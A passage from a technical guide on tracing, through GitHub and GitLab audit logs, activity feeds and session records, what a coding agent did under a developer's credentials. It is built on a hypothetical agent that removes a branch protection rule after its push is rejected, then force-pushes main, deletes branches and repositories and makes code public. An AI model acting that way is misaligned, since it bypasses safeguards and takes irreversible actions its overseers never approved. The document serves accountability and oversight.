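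GitHub doesn't mention any setting that an administrator must turn on for the push log. DagsHub's *Audit logging*, an older copy of GitHub's documentation, describes the log as covering every Git push operation. The push log is therefore a better starting point on Enterprise Server than the `git.push` entry, which exists only if an administrator has enabled Git events. That entry also lacks the branch, the commit IDs and any mark for a force push.

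### Refs that the agent changes through the API

So far, the agent has used `git push`. It could have carried out (b) and (c) through the API instead, with these two requests:

```
PATCH /repos/example-org/app/git/refs/heads/main
      {"sha": "ID-OF-COMMIT-B", "force": true}

DELETE /repos/example-org/app/git/refs/heads/release-2
```

GitHub does not document whether either request produces a `git.push` entry. The entry's description mentions only changes that someone pushed to a repository. The names of its two transport protocol fields suggest that it covers pushes made through Git itself, over SSH or HTTPS, and not API requests. An owner can test this by moving a branch through the API in a spare repository and then requesting the Git events for those few minutes. Without such a test, a missing `git.push` entry is not evidence that no branch changed.

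The activity view is more likely to include a ref change made through the API. It isn't limited to changes made over Git's own protocols, since it lists pull request merges, which people often carry out on the website without pushing from a clone. GitHub does not confirm that the view includes API changes, but the owner could check this in the same test.

Enterprises can also record the API requests themselves, as `api.request` entries. These entries have fields for the request's method, address, query string and body, and for the status code of GitHub's reply, as GitHub lists them. The request that overwrote `main` might look like this:

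```json
{
  "action": "api.request",
  "actor": "dana",
  "repo": "example-org/app",
  "request_method": "PATCH",
  "url_path": "/repos/example-org/app/git/refs/heads/main",
  "request_body": "{\"sha\": \"ID-OF-COMMIT-B\", \"force\": true}",
  "status_code": 200
}
```

From this entry, the colleagues could tell that the agent requested a forced update of `main` and that GitHub accepted it. They would also have the new commit ID if `request_body` contains the whole body, but GitHub does not specify whether it does. They would not have the ID of commit A, because the agent did not have to send it. The entry for the deletion would contain the branch's name in the address but no commit ID. Even if the agent had looked up `release-2` first, the ID would have been in GitHub's reply, for which the only listed field is the status code.

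This record also needs more preparation than the others. GitHub provides it only through streaming, so the enterprise must have set up a stream before the agent acted. An owner must also have enabled API request events in the enterprise's audit log settings. An organization that doesn't belong to an enterprise can't get these entries.

API requests to public repositories don't appear in the stream, according to GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025). In the example, the agent made the repository public at 14:09:30, after it had overwritten `main` and deleted `release-2`. If it had made the repository public first, GitHub would have left the requests for both changes out of the stream.

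GraphQL requests to private repositories may also be missing. GraphQL is GitHub's second programming interface, and it too can move and delete refs. GitHub's *API requests are available via audit log streaming*, which announced the earlier public beta, mentioned only REST API calls. The announcement of the general release mentions API requests without specifying the interface, so an enterprise that relies on this record should test GraphQL requests as well.

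### Signs that a rule blocked a push or someone bypassed it

A push to a protected branch can create its own audit log entry, either `protected_branch.rejected_ref_update` if GitHub blocked the push or `protected_branch.policy_override` if an administrator made it despite the branch's protection rule.

Neither is a Git event, so an owner can find them by searching the `protected_branch` category, without a stream or an API request. The branch must have had a protection rule at the time, but no other setup appears to be necessary. Together with the entries for changed rules, they help explain how a destructive push got through:

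| Entries around the time of the push | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A rejection, and no later change to the rule | The rule blocked the push |
| A rejection, then a deleted or weakened rule, then a push | Someone removed the obstacle and tried again |
| An override | An administrator's push went through despite the rule |
| None of these | No rule applied to the push, or the entries have expired |

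Dana's agent left log entries that match the pattern in the second row. No restriction remained by its second attempt, so the successful push should have no `policy_override` entry. The order of events matters for the repair because the failed first push put a copy of commit A's ID in the organization log. If the agent had removed the protection before that push, GitHub would have had nothing to reject, and the log would probably not contain the ID.

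The colleagues should still compare that ID with the one in the activity view, because a colleague could have pushed to `main` between the agent's two attempts. The ID in the rejection entry would then have been out of date by the time the force push went through.

An override entry should be a better source because it records a push that GitHub accepted, so its `before` value should not be out of date in this way. GitHub recommends checking `policy_override` entries, Git events and the workflow's logs when investigating a suspicious workflow. An agent that runs inside a workflow could leave evidence in all three.

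The missing entries for `release-2` are less informative because the branch had no protection in the example, so GitHub had no reason to reject its deletion. Both entries are also named after branch protection, so an organization that uses only rulesets should check that it gets equivalent entries before relying on them.

### What each record contains for acts (b) and (c)

None of these records stores the lost commits, but once the colleagues have a commit's ID, they can try to open that commit on GitHub. If the page loads, the commit still exists there. A working comparison in the activity view also suggests that it does. The table compares the records on all five questions, assuming any necessary setup was in place.

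| Record | Who | What changed | When | Before-state | Does the lost content still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git.push` | Account | Only the repository; (b) and (c) look alike | Yes | No | No answer |
| Activity view and its API | Account | Branch and type of change | Yes | Old commit ID for both | A working comparison suggests that it does |
| Push webhook | Account | Branch, and whether the push forced or deleted it | Yes | Old commit ID for both | No answer |
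| Events feed | Account | (b): branch, but no mark for a force push; (c): name of the deleted branch | Yes | (b): old commit ID; (c): only from an earlier push event | No answer |
| Enterprise Server push log | Account | Branch, and whether it was a force push | Probably, but not documented | Old commit ID for both | No answer |
| `api.request`, if the agent used the API | Account | Branch and requested change | Yes | No | No answer |
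| `rejected_ref_update` | Account | (b): the failed first attempt; (c): no entry | Yes | (b): probably the old commit ID | No answer |
| `policy_override` | No entry in this example | No entry | No entry | No entry | No answer |

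## GitLab's audit events and push records

GitLab also splits the evidence between audit events, which cover changed settings and deleted repositories, and an activity feed, which contains the commit IDs for pushes. GitLab keeps each repository inside a project, along with its issues, merge requests and settings. Projects can belong to groups, which are similar to GitHub's organizations. In the GitLab version of the example, `app` and `old-tools` are projects in the group `example-group`, and Dana has permission to do all five things to them.

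### What an audit event contains

Act (d), making `app` public, might produce the event below. The field names come from GitLab's *Audit event schema and examples*, and the values are invented.

```json
{
  "id": "1",
  "author_id": 7,
  "author_name": "Dana",
  "entity_id": 29,
  "entity_type": "Project",
  "entity_path": "example-group/app",
  "target_id": 29,
  "target_type": "Project",
  "target_details": "app",
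  "event_type": "project_visibility_level_updated",
  "ip_address": "192.0.2.10",
  "created_at": "2026-10-05T14:09:30.000Z",
  "details": { "author_name": "Dana" }
}
```

The author is the actor. If a service account acts on behalf of a named person, the author is the service account and `details` identifies the person. The entity is the project, group or other object the event belongs to, and the target is the thing that changed. Here both are the same project. For a change to a protected branch, the entity is probably the project and the target the branch.

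This is the event as GitLab streams it to a customer's own store. Saved events lack seven of the 13 fields: the author's name, the entity's path, the IP address, the event type and the three target fields. Some of the missing information may be in `details`, since GitLab's longer examples repeat the author's name, the target, the path and the IP address there. Those examples don't repeat the event type, so a script that reads saved events can't count on finding a type name such as `project_visibility_level_updated`.

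If GitLab recorded a setting's old value, it would also be in `details`. That field has no fixed schema, and the list of event types doesn't show what each type puts in it. GitHub names its old-value fields inconsistently, but its list shows which entries have one. The quickest way to find out on GitLab is to change the same setting in a spare project and read the event.

### Saved events and streamed events

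GitLab's *Audit event types* lists hundreds of event types and shows which GitLab version introduced each one and whether GitLab saves it to the database. GitLab saves most of them, and customers on the Premium and Ultimate plans can read the saved events on a web page or through the API. Ultimate customers can also stream events of every type to an external destination.

GitLab streams some types without saving them. If no destination existed when the agent acted, there is no audit event of those types to find afterwards. Pushes fall into this group, and so do several other things that an agent might do while tidying up:

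| Action | Event type, streamed only |
|---|---|
| Deleting an issue | `delete_issue` |
| Deleting a merge request | `delete_merge_request` |
| Deleting a comment | `comment_deleted` |
| Changing a project's description | `project_description_updated` |

An agent could therefore delete a hundred old issues without GitLab saving any audit events for the deletions. GitLab does save one, `release_deleted_audit_event`, when an agent deletes a release.

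### Events for protection, access and visibility

GitLab saves the events for the settings that matter most here:

| Change | Saved event types |
|---|---|
| Branch gains or loses protection | `protected_branch_created`, `protected_branch_removed` |
| Protected branch starts or stops allowing force pushes | `protected_branch_allow_force_push_updated` |
| Other settings of a protected branch change | `protected_branch_updated`, `protected_branch_code_owner_approval_required_updated` |
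| Member joins, leaves, or gets a different role or expiry date | `member_created`, `member_destroyed`, `member_updated` |
| Another group gains or loses access to a project, or its access changes | `project_group_link_created`, `project_group_link_deleted`, `project_group_link_updated` |
| Project or group gets a different visibility | `project_visibility_level_updated`, `group_visibility_level_updated` |
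| Project gets a different default branch | `project_default_branch_updated` |
| Push rule changes | Twelve types that begin with `project_push_rules_`, and twelve with `group_push_rules_` |

For act (a), the agent could have removed the protection on `main` or changed only the setting for force pushes. The setting change is easier to reverse because, as on GitHub, the colleagues can infer the old value from the new one. To restore the protection after a `protected_branch_removed` event, they would need to know who was allowed to push and merge. If `details` doesn't contain this, they could look next at the `protected_branch_created` event and any later updates.

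Push rules are conditions that GitLab checks when someone pushes. They can set the format of commit messages, limit file size, or stop people from deleting tags with `git push`. Each rule has its own event type, so a streamed event shows which rule changed even if `details` is unhelpful. GitLab added all but one of the project-level event types in version 18.6, so self-hosted instances on older versions won't have them.

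GitLab saves an audit event when someone creates or deletes a webhook, but its list of event types has none for editing one. An agent that pointed an existing webhook at another server might therefore leave no audit event. GitHub logs this change but doesn't record the old address.

GitLab projects can be private, internal or public, so if `details` lacks the old visibility for act (d), the colleagues can't infer it from the new one. For example, a project that is now public could have been private or internal before.

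GitLab offers more evidence than GitHub about who saw the code, but only to customers who stream audit events. Since version 19.0, it has streamed `repository_file_accessed_web` when a signed-in user views a file on the website, and `repository_file_accessed_api` when one reads a file through the API. GitHub doesn't log page views. GitLab saves an event when someone downloads the repository of a private or internal project, but for a public project it only streams the event. It doesn't capture Git operations or downloads by people who aren't signed in, so a stranger could copy the code without leaving an audit event.

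### Deleting a project

On GitHub, act (e) leaves one entry, `repo.destroy`. GitLab can delete a project in two steps. It saves `project_deletion_marked` when someone marks the project for deletion and `project_destroyed` when the project is destroyed. If the colleagues find only the first event for `old-tools`, the project may still be waiting for deletion. Projects scheduled for deletion because nobody was using them have a different event type, `inactive_project_scheduled_for_deletion`, so the colleagues can tell such a case from something the agent did.

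The two deletion types have group or instance scope, where an instance is a whole GitLab installation. Their records are therefore in the group's audit events, which remain available after the project's own pages are gone.

GitLab also logs `project_restored` when someone brings a project back. GitHub's `repo` category has no equivalent. GitLab's deletion events, like GitHub's, don't preserve the repository's contents. The documented schema has no field for the repository's branches or their latest commits, although `details` could contain something useful.

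As on GitHub, someone may have renamed or moved a missing project instead of deleting it. `project_path_updated` and `project_namespace_updated` cover those cases.

### What `repository_git_operation` records

When a signed-in user pushes, pulls or clones, GitLab can stream a `repository_git_operation` event. It is the closest equivalent to GitHub's `git.push`. For act (b), the main fields might be:

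```json
{
  "author_name": "Dana",
  "entity_path": "example-group/app",
  "event_type": "repository_git_operation",
  "created_at": "2026-10-05T14:03:02.000Z",
  "details": {
    "custom_message": {
      "protocol": "ssh",
      "action": "git-receive-pack",
      "written_bytes": 350,
      "received_bytes": 4200,
      "gl_key_type": "key",
      "gl_key_id": 24
    }
  }
}
```

`git-receive-pack` is Git's name for the program that accepts a push. GitLab's two detailed examples are both fetches, with the action `git-upload-pack`, so `git-receive-pack` as the action for a push is an inference from Git's terms. Neither example includes a branch name or a commit ID.

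The fields describing the SSH key are more useful. `gl_key_type` distinguishes a user's SSH key from a deploy key, and `gl_key_id` identifies the particular key. If Dana had given the agent its own SSH key, `gl_key_id` would distinguish the agent's pushes from Dana's, but in the running example they share a key.

The byte counts are weak evidence of what happened. `received_bytes` measures the data the server received from the client. Deleting `release-2` sends no commits, so its event should have a much smaller count than the force push that uploaded commit B. But a force push back to a commit the server already has would also send very little.

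An event may not mean that the push succeeded. GitLab omits the byte counts when a request fails before any data moves, which implies that failed requests can also produce events. The agent's first attempt, which the protection on `main` blocked, might therefore leave an event that looks like the one for the successful attempt. GitLab lists no separate event type for a rejected push, so it probably has no counterpart to the GitHub entry where the colleagues found a copy of commit A's ID.

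Streamed audit events don't distinguish force pushes from regular ones either. GitLab's *Differentiate between regular push and force push for audit event streaming*, a feature request, describes the two payloads as identical except for the event's ID and time. Byte counts wouldn't identify a force push, because they also vary between regular pushes.

The event's original purpose partly explains why it doesn't show what a push changed. GitLab's *Add git audit streaming events*, the code change that introduced it, was meant to show administrators which people had downloaded a repository, especially before leaving their jobs. Its developer first tried to generate the event in Gitaly, the part of GitLab that handles Git requests. But Gitaly didn't have information about which user had made the request, and it would have sent many messages for repositories that didn't need the feature. The developer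 therefore used the web application, which checks whether an account may access a project. The event records the account, project and protocol, which are enough to show who downloaded code.

GitLab streams these events without saving them because there are so many. GitLab's *Git fetch actions*, the issue that proposed the event for fetches, argued that saving one for every Git action would create too much data to store. According to GitLab's incident report *2022-04-13* (2022), turning on streaming for these events on GitLab.com led to occasional server errors for people using Git, affecting fewer than 5% of users.

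### Branch deletions that bypass a policy

The July 2026 edition of GitLab's list of audit event types, which covers versions up to 19.2, has no type for an ordinary branch deletion or a force push. It does have types for some cases where an account bypasses a security policy. These policies can block changes to protected branches and specify exceptions.

Two types, both new in GitLab 18.9, cover the deletion of a protected branch through such an exception:

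- `security_policy_access_token_branch_deletion_bypass`, when the exception is for an access token
- `security_policy_service_account_branch_deletion_bypass`, when it is for a service account

GitLab saves both. These records could reveal a hosted agent that uses a service account, if the company protects the branch with a policy and has exempted that account. They would not reveal act (c), because nobody had protected `release-2` and the agent used Dana's SSH key.

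GitLab has similar event types for pushes that bypass a policy, including `security_policy_user_push_bypass` for exempted users. The list has no matching type for a user who deletes a branch, so the colleagues would have to look outside the audit events for most deletions.

Three other saved events are worth checking when content is missing. `project_blobs_removal` records the removal of stored file contents through GitLab's settings or its GraphQL API, and `project_text_replacement` records the replacement of text in the same ways. An agent could use either function to alter a project's history without running `git push`. `manually_trigger_housekeeping` records a request to clean up the repository. If the request came after the force push, the colleagues should check quickly whether commit A still exists.

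### The activity feed and the events API

GitLab's activity feed contains the commit IDs that its audit events lack. It covers everyday events such as comments, closed issues and pushes, and software can read it through the API. According to GitLab's *Events API*, this API is available on every plan, including Free.

GitLab once also had a saved audit event for pushes. It decided to remove that event partly because it duplicated the push records in the feed (GitLab, *Audit Events*) and partly because it slowed the system down. The event had always been off by default (GitLab, 2022). That change left the push records in the feed but didn't add them to the project's audit log, so someone who searches only the audit events can easily miss them.

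With GitLab's command-line tool, the colleagues could request the pushes to `app` on 5 October like this:

```
glab api "projects/example-group%2Fapp/events?action=pushed&after=2026-10-04&before=2026-10-06"
```

`%2F` stands for the slash in the project's path. Unlike the fields of the same names in GitHub's activity records, `before` and `after` are dates here, not commit IDs. The part of the response for act (b) should look something like this:

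```json
{
  "action_name": "pushed",
  "author_username": "dana",
  "push_data": {
    "commit_count": 1,
    "action": "pushed",
    "ref_type": "branch",
    "commit_from": "ID-OF-COMMIT-A",
    "commit_to": "ID-OF-COMMIT-B",
    "ref": "main",
    "commit_title": "Tidy up recent work"
  }
}
```

The colleagues can take commit A's ID from `commit_from` and use it to repair `main`. GitLab's sample push has no `created_at` field, but most of the other sample events do, so a real response probably includes the time.

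For act (c), `ref` should be `release-2` and `commit_from` should be the branch's last commit. GitLab's documentation of this API shows only an ordinary push, so it is worth confirming these values by deleting a branch in a spare project. The filter for pushes should also return deletions, since GitLab's *Contributions calendar* counts pushing commits and deleting them as the same kind of event. If `release-2` doesn't appear, the colleagues can repeat the request without the filter.

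A colleague who doesn't yet know which projects the agent worked in can request the events of Dana's account instead. This request needs a token with the `read_user` or `api` scope and returns pushes to different projects together.

#### Recognizing a force push

`push_data` has no field for whether a push was forced, so the colleagues would have to run the same `git merge-base` check as for GitHub's events feed. The activity on a merge request may not help much either. GitLab's *Explicitly mark force-pushes as such in MR activity / notes* says that readers have to work out what happened from hashes and commit messages, and proposes labeling force pushes there.

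In GitLab's *Mark types of push*, an administrator asks for a quick way to tell whether someone force-pushed a branch or deleted and recreated it. GitHub's activity view can filter for force pushes, which makes them much easier to find there.

#### Pushes that change many branches

The feed can also lose the commit IDs when an agent changes several branches at once. By default, GitLab creates one bulk event if a push affects more than three branches and tags, according to GitLab's *Push event activities limit and bulk push events*. Tidying up old release branches could easily exceed that limit:

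```
git push origin --delete release-1 release-2 release-3 release-4
```

The resulting event would have a `ref_count` of 4, but `ref`, `commit_from` and `commit_to` would be null. The colleagues would know that Dana's account had pushed changes to four refs, but not which refs or which commits they had pointed to. If the agent had deleted the branches one at a time, the feed should have contained all four names and commit IDs.

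Earlier push events can fill some of this gap. The colleagues can list the branches in those events and compare them with the branches that still exist. For each missing branch, the `commit_to` value of its last push should be the commit they need. This won't work for a branch whose earlier pushes were also part of bulk events, or whose events GitLab has removed.

An administrator of a self-managed or Dedicated installation can raise the limit. Setting it to 0 doesn't turn it off. The limit for webhooks is a separate setting, so a company that saves its push webhooks needs to check both. GitLab also suggests splitting large pushes. A company could instruct its agents to do this, but it would then depend on them to comply.

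#### How long the feed lasts

GitLab says it removes user activity events after three years. In version 17.6, a clean-up program, *prune_old_events_worker.rb*, deletes events older than three years and a day, up to 10,000 at a time. It selects events by age, whatever their type, so it deletes push events too. The program does nothing if its feature flag is off, so an installation could have older events. Three years is much longer than the 30 days covered by GitHub's events feed.

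### The five acts on GitHub and GitLab

The table shows the best ordinary record for each action on both platforms. It leaves out webhooks and streams, which someone must have set up beforehand.

| Act | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| (a) turns off protection on `main` | Audit log entry; most old settings missing for a branch protection rule, but much better for a ruleset | Saved audit event; old settings only if `details` contains them |
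| (b) force-pushes `main` | Activity view, with both commit IDs and a force-push label | Activity feed, with both commit IDs but no force-push label |
| (c) deletes `release-2` | Activity view, with the last commit ID | Activity feed, which should have the last commit ID unless the deletion was part of a bulk push |
| (d) makes the repository public | Audit log entry with the old visibility | Saved audit event; old visibility only if `details` contains it |
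| (e) deletes a second repository | `repo.destroy`, without the content | `project_deletion_marked`, then `project_destroyed`; no documented field for the content |

On GitLab's Free plan, the colleagues could still find the commit IDs for (b) and (c), but they would have no audit events for the other three acts. The activity feed wouldn't show the deletion of `old-tools` either, because GitLab's list of contribution events includes creating a project but not deleting one.

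## Telling an agent's action from a person's

In every record so far, the actor is Dana's account, although an agent did the work. Whether Dana's colleagues can discover this depends mainly on who runs the agent. GitHub and GitLab label much of what their own hosted agents do, because they issue the credential and start the session. They can't observe an agent on Dana's machine in the same way, so the colleagues would have to infer its role from the credential, the software that made the request and any log the agent kept.

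### Agents that GitHub runs

Suppose Dana had given the tidying to Copilot cloud agent and it had opened a pull request. The enterprise's audit log might then contain this entry, with invented values:

```json
{
  "action": "pull_request.create",
  "actor": "Copilot",
  "actor_is_agent": true,
  "agent_session_id": "SESSION-1",
  "user": "dana",
  "repo": "example-org/app"
}
```

According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, `actor_is_agent` is always true in an entry for an agent's action. `agent_session_id` identifies the agent session, which is one run of the agent on a task, and is absent if the event didn't result from a session. `user` is the person who initiated the action. In ordinary entries, `user` is the account the action affected, so a script that assumes this meaning everywhere would mistake the person who initiated an agent's action for the account it affected.

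An enterprise owner can list such entries with the filter `actor:Copilot`. The filter finds what Copilot did under its own name on GitHub's website. It can't find entries for a local agent that used Dana's token, because their actor is `dana`. An entry without `actor_is_agent` could therefore be an agent's work.

The agent's commits also carry labels. Copilot is the author of each one and the person who assigned the task is the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. Since March 2026, the commit message has also contained a link to the session log:

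```
Remove unused scripts

Co-authored-by: dana <dana@example.com>
Agent-Logs-Url: LINK-TO-THE-SESSION-LOG
```

Lines like the last two are called trailers. Removing a trailer creates a different commit, but this can easily happen by accident. For example, a squash merge combines a branch's commits into a new one, whose message may omit the link. Changes that create no commit, such as deleting a branch or editing a setting, have no trailer.

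Someone investigating why an agent made a change would want its prompts, the model's responses and the tool calls (the model's requests to run a command or use a service). In July 2026, GitHub began offering this data to some enterprises as a preview. The preview covers cloud agents, Copilot CLI, Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio and partners' code editors. An enterprise can stream the data to its own store or request the last 48 hours through the API, but it must first enable both options in its Copilot settings.

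Each streamed record contains one request or response, with the user's ID, the time and the text. If a record would exceed 1 MB, GitHub cuts the text and sets the `truncated` field to true. The preview is available only to enterprises that use Enterprise Managed Users or store their data in a chosen region. It also covers only Copilot, so an enterprise whose developers use Claude Code or Codex would need another record of those sessions.

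### Composite identity on GitLab

GitLab links a hosted agent's actions to the person who started it through a composite identity, which combines the agent's service account and a human user in one token. If every entry named only the service account as its author, readers could tell that an agent acted but not who had started it. GitLab first made composite identity available in version 17.8 (GitLab, 2025).

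When an agent with a composite identity deletes an issue label, for example, the audit event might include these fields:

```json
{
  "author_id": 91,
  "author_name": "Tidy-up agent on behalf of @dana",
  "event_type": "label_deleted",
  "details": {
    "author_class": "Gitlab::Audit::CompositeIdentityAuthor",
    "human_author_id": 7,
    "human_author_name": "Dana",
    "human_author_username": "dana"
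  }
}
```

The number 91 belongs to the service account and 7 to Dana. GitLab cuts `author_name` at 255 characters, so a script should identify the person from the `human_author_` fields. Events about an agent's session also have those fields but lack this value of `author_class`, so GitLab advises filtering for events that have a `human_author_id` to find both kinds.

A similar-looking field, `duo_related`, serves a different purpose. GitLab documents it for two events, which occur when a setting for its agent platform changes and when one of the platform's service accounts is removed from a project or group. Filtering on `duo_related` would find people configuring the platform but miss most of what agents do there.

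The composite identity also limits what the agent can do. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that the service account has the Developer role and that the agent gets either that role or the user's, whichever is more restrictive. Even if Dana owns the group, the agent can't use an owner's extra rights. But it can access any project that both Dana and the service account can, even if Dana has never used the agent there.

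Some of GitLab's own agents work without a composite identity. One is GitLab Duo Agentic Chat, the assistant in GitLab's website and in code editors. Another is a scheduled automation, which runs under a dedicated service account with no human user behind it, so the colleagues would have to find out who set up the schedule.

When an agent's service account creates commits and opens a merge request, GitLab shows the human who asked for the work as the merge request's author. It does this because many companies must prevent people from approving their own changes, and GitLab treats asking an agent for code as writing it. Someone who looks at the merge request without checking the commits, which show the service account, would think that the human wrote the code.

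Companies that build their own agents on this system should avoid having those agents share an account. GitLab points out in its developer guide, *Composite Identity*, that sharing one service account across features makes their actions harder to tell apart.

### GitLab's session and tool events

GitLab has added records of agent sessions in several versions, so a self-hosted installation may have only some of them. GitLab lists these types, among others:

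| Version | Event types | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8 | `duo_session_created`, `duo_session_started`, `duo_session_finished`, `duo_session_failed`, `duo_session_stopped` | The stages of a session |
| 18.9 | `duo_session_resumed` | A session that continues after a break |
| 18.11 | `third_party_agent_token_created` | A new access token for another company's agent |
| 19.0 | Eleven types, including `ai_agent_session_started`, `ai_llm_input_sent` and `ai_tool_invoked` | Prompts, responses, tool calls and messages within a session |
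| 19.0 | `composite_oauth_token_created`, `duo_session_deleted` | A new composite token, and the deletion of a session |
| 19.2 | `ai_audit_events_storage_enabled_updated` | A change to the setting that controls storage |

Event types that begin with `duo_session_` show that a session took place, and the others from version 19.0 can show what the agent did in it. For a branch deletion, `ai_tool_invoked` should identify the tool the agent used, and `ai_tool_response_received` covers the result. `duo_tool_call_approved` records that someone approved a tool call, which would help settle whether Dana agreed to a destructive step, but GitLab only streams this event and does not store it.

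The author differs between these events. In GitLab's plan for the session events, *DAP Session Lifecycle Audit Events*, the author of `duo_session_created` is the human who created the session. The target is the session, and the target details contain the agent's name and a session number. The author of `ai_agent_session_started` is the service account, so a search for that account alone would probably miss the creation of the session.

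By default, GitLab doesn't save the eleven detailed types. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, to save them, an owner or security manager must turn on "Store AI audit events" for a group or project before the session runs. A group can lock the setting so that its projects can't change it. Streaming works regardless of this setting. A customer that runs its own AI Gateway, the service that connects GitLab to the models, must also configure the gateway to forward the events.

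When session storage is on, the owner of a top-level group can open a list of sessions and filter it by project, date and the person who started each one. Selecting a session shows its events in order. For some agents, GitLab keeps only metadata, such as the status, times and tool names, so the owner might learn that the agent ran a command but not which one.

GitLab still describes its AI audit events as a beta feature, and the author they record depends on the token the session uses. If a session runs on a person's own token, GitLab records that person as the author and adds no `human_author_` fields. The session events still show that an agent was involved, but an ordinary audit event from the same session could look as if the person had acted alone.

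### An agent with the developer's credentials

When an agent uses Dana's credentials, as in the example, some fields other than `actor` narrow down the possibilities, but each has limits.

#### Requesting software

The sample entries for acts (a), (d) and (e) have `curl/8.7.1` as their `user_agent` because the agent sent its requests with curl, a command-line program that Dana could have used to send the same requests.

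GitHub's own command-line tool provides more information. Version 2.89.0 began to record an agent's use of the tool in this text, according to GitHub's release notes. The tool adds a suffix made up of `Agent/` and the agent's name. The command `gh api`, which an agent could use for all five acts, at first lacked the suffix because it built its requests separately. A later code change on GitHub added it.

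Finding the suffix in an audit log entry is good evidence that an agent ran the tool, although any program can send the same text. GitHub doesn't confirm that the audit log keeps the suffix, so an owner should test this by having an agent make a harmless change and checking the entry. A missing suffix proves little, since Dana's agent used curl and `git` and would have left none.

Masiero reports in *GitHub CLI introduces default telemetry collection* that the tool also collects usage data with a field for the agent. GitHub keeps this data under pseudonyms in its internal analytics, so the colleagues can't use it to examine what happened during Dana's afternoon.

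#### Token and key

The `programmatic_access_type` field gives the kind of credential, such as a personal access token. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, an entry includes authentication details if the action took place outside GitHub's website. For act (d), those details would rule out Dana clicking through the settings page, but not Dana running a script. An agent can also control a web browser, and its actions would then look like a person's clicks.

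`hashed_token` is more specific. It contains the token's SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length value that identifies the token without revealing it. If Dana created the token for this agent and used it nowhere else, the hash ties an entry to the agent. If the agent ran `gh` under Dana's existing login, both would have used the same token, so their entries would have the same hash.

GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* also includes a `token_id` field, which GitHub doesn't define. An owner who finds one suspicious entry can search for others with the same hash or token ID, even if nobody still has the token. A third field, `token_scopes`, lists the token's permissions where they apply. It can show that a token could delete a repository, but not whether a person or an agent used it.

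Push entries may identify the SSH key in the same way. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced hashes for tokens, SSH keys and deploy keys in Git events. The colleagues could compare the key's hash in acts (b) and (c) with its hash in an ordinary push by Dana, but the hashes would match because Dana and the agent share a key.

GitLab's documented schema has no field for a token, only the key's ID in streamed events for pushes over SSH.

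#### IP address and timing

An IP address shows which network a request came from. Dana and the agent worked on the same machine, so their requests would show the same address. An unfamiliar address would be more useful, because it could mean that the agent ran on a rented server or that someone had stolen the token. GitLab 19.1 added an event for possible token theft, `personal_access_token_used_from_unseen_ip`. GitHub's common fields don't include an IP address, so an owner would need to check whether their own log shows one.

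Timing can suggest automation. A person can't delete forty branches in three seconds by clicking buttons, but they can write a loop that does it. Dana's five actions took about ten minutes, a pace anyone at a keyboard could match. If Dana was giving a presentation at the time, the colleagues can rule out Dana doing it by hand, but they still have to determine whether it was an agent, a scheduled script or an intruder.

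#### Trailers

Commit B's message might end with a line such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. Many local agents add one, and it is often the quickest sign of an agent. It means the agent probably helped create the commit. The force push was a separate act, which Dana could have done by hand afterwards.

A missing trailer is even weaker evidence of who made a change. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and that users and administrators can turn off Cursor's. In Visual Studio Code, the default for adding Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases, so two developers doing the same work in different versions could leave different trailers.

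### Session data on the developer's machine

GitHub says its audit log doesn't include session data from local clients, such as the prompts a user sends to Copilot. It suggests a custom solution to collect this data, and says companies have used hooks, small programs that run at set points in a session, to send Copilot CLI events to their own logging service. The preview described earlier now delivers some of this data to enterprises that qualify, separately from the audit log's entries.

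For other agents, the colleagues depend on whatever the program saved on Dana's machine, such as a session file or the terminal's history. An agent that can run commands there can usually delete those files, and it might do so while cleaning up, without meaning to hide its work. A copy on another server is better evidence because the agent can't change it.

Some companies route their agents' requests through a gateway that makes such copies. Coder sells one that stores people's prompts, the agents' tool calls and the model's reasoning. It discards the model's other text because, according to Coder, text alone can't affect outside systems. Dana's colleagues could use the reasoning to learn why the agent removed the branch protection instead of stopping when its push failed.

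### Giving an agent its own identity

The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own token. The actor is still `dana`, but the token's hash distinguishes the agent's API requests from Dana's. A separate SSH key does the same for pushes. If Dana uses either one for other work, even for a single manual command, the evidence becomes ambiguous.

An agent with its own account appears as the actor, so even the activity view, which has no token fields, shows that the agent acted. But several people may use the same agent. GitHub's hosted agent has a `user` field that identifies the person, and GitLab has composite identity for the same purpose. An ordinary service account has neither, so the company would need its own record of who started each task.

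A GitHub App can act as an app installation, with its own name as the actor, or on behalf of a user. The agent is easier to find in the log when it uses an installation token. A token that acts on behalf of a user ties the action to a person, and an owner should check which actor the log entry shows before relying on that entry.

A separate identity also lets the company give the agent fewer rights than Dana has. Without admin rights, the agent could not have carried out acts (a), (d) or (e). These limits hold only if the agent can't reach Dana's credentials. An agent that runs under Dana's login on the same machine may still find the SSH key and push as Dana.

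### Studies of agents' traces

Researchers who want to measure agents' work on GitHub face the same problem on a larger scale. They can't read other people's audit logs, so they use public traces such as account names, branch names and commit trailers. Their results give some idea of how much agent activity is unlabeled.

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, introduced AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents. It contained 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories, which the researchers found with one rule for each agent:

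| Agent | Rule | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name begins with `codex/` | 411,621 |
| Devin | Author is `devin-ai-integration[bot]` | 24,893 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name begins with `copilot/`, and the user is Copilot | 16,531 |
| Cursor | Branch name begins with `cursor/` | 1,981 |
| Claude Code | Text contains `Co-Authored-By: Claude` | 1,509 |

*AIDev* (2026) describes a later release with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Many studies use a smaller selection from it. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), for example, used 33,596 pull requests from repositories with at least 100 stars, and only 459 of those pull requests came from Claude Code.

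The rules depend on default settings. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that Claude Code users can disable its traces in commits and that Codex users can change its branch-name prefix. A person can also name a branch `codex/something`. To keep up with such variation, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) compiled a longer list of traces from agents' documentation and known repositories. The list keeps only traces that returned enough results in GitHub searches without too many false positives.

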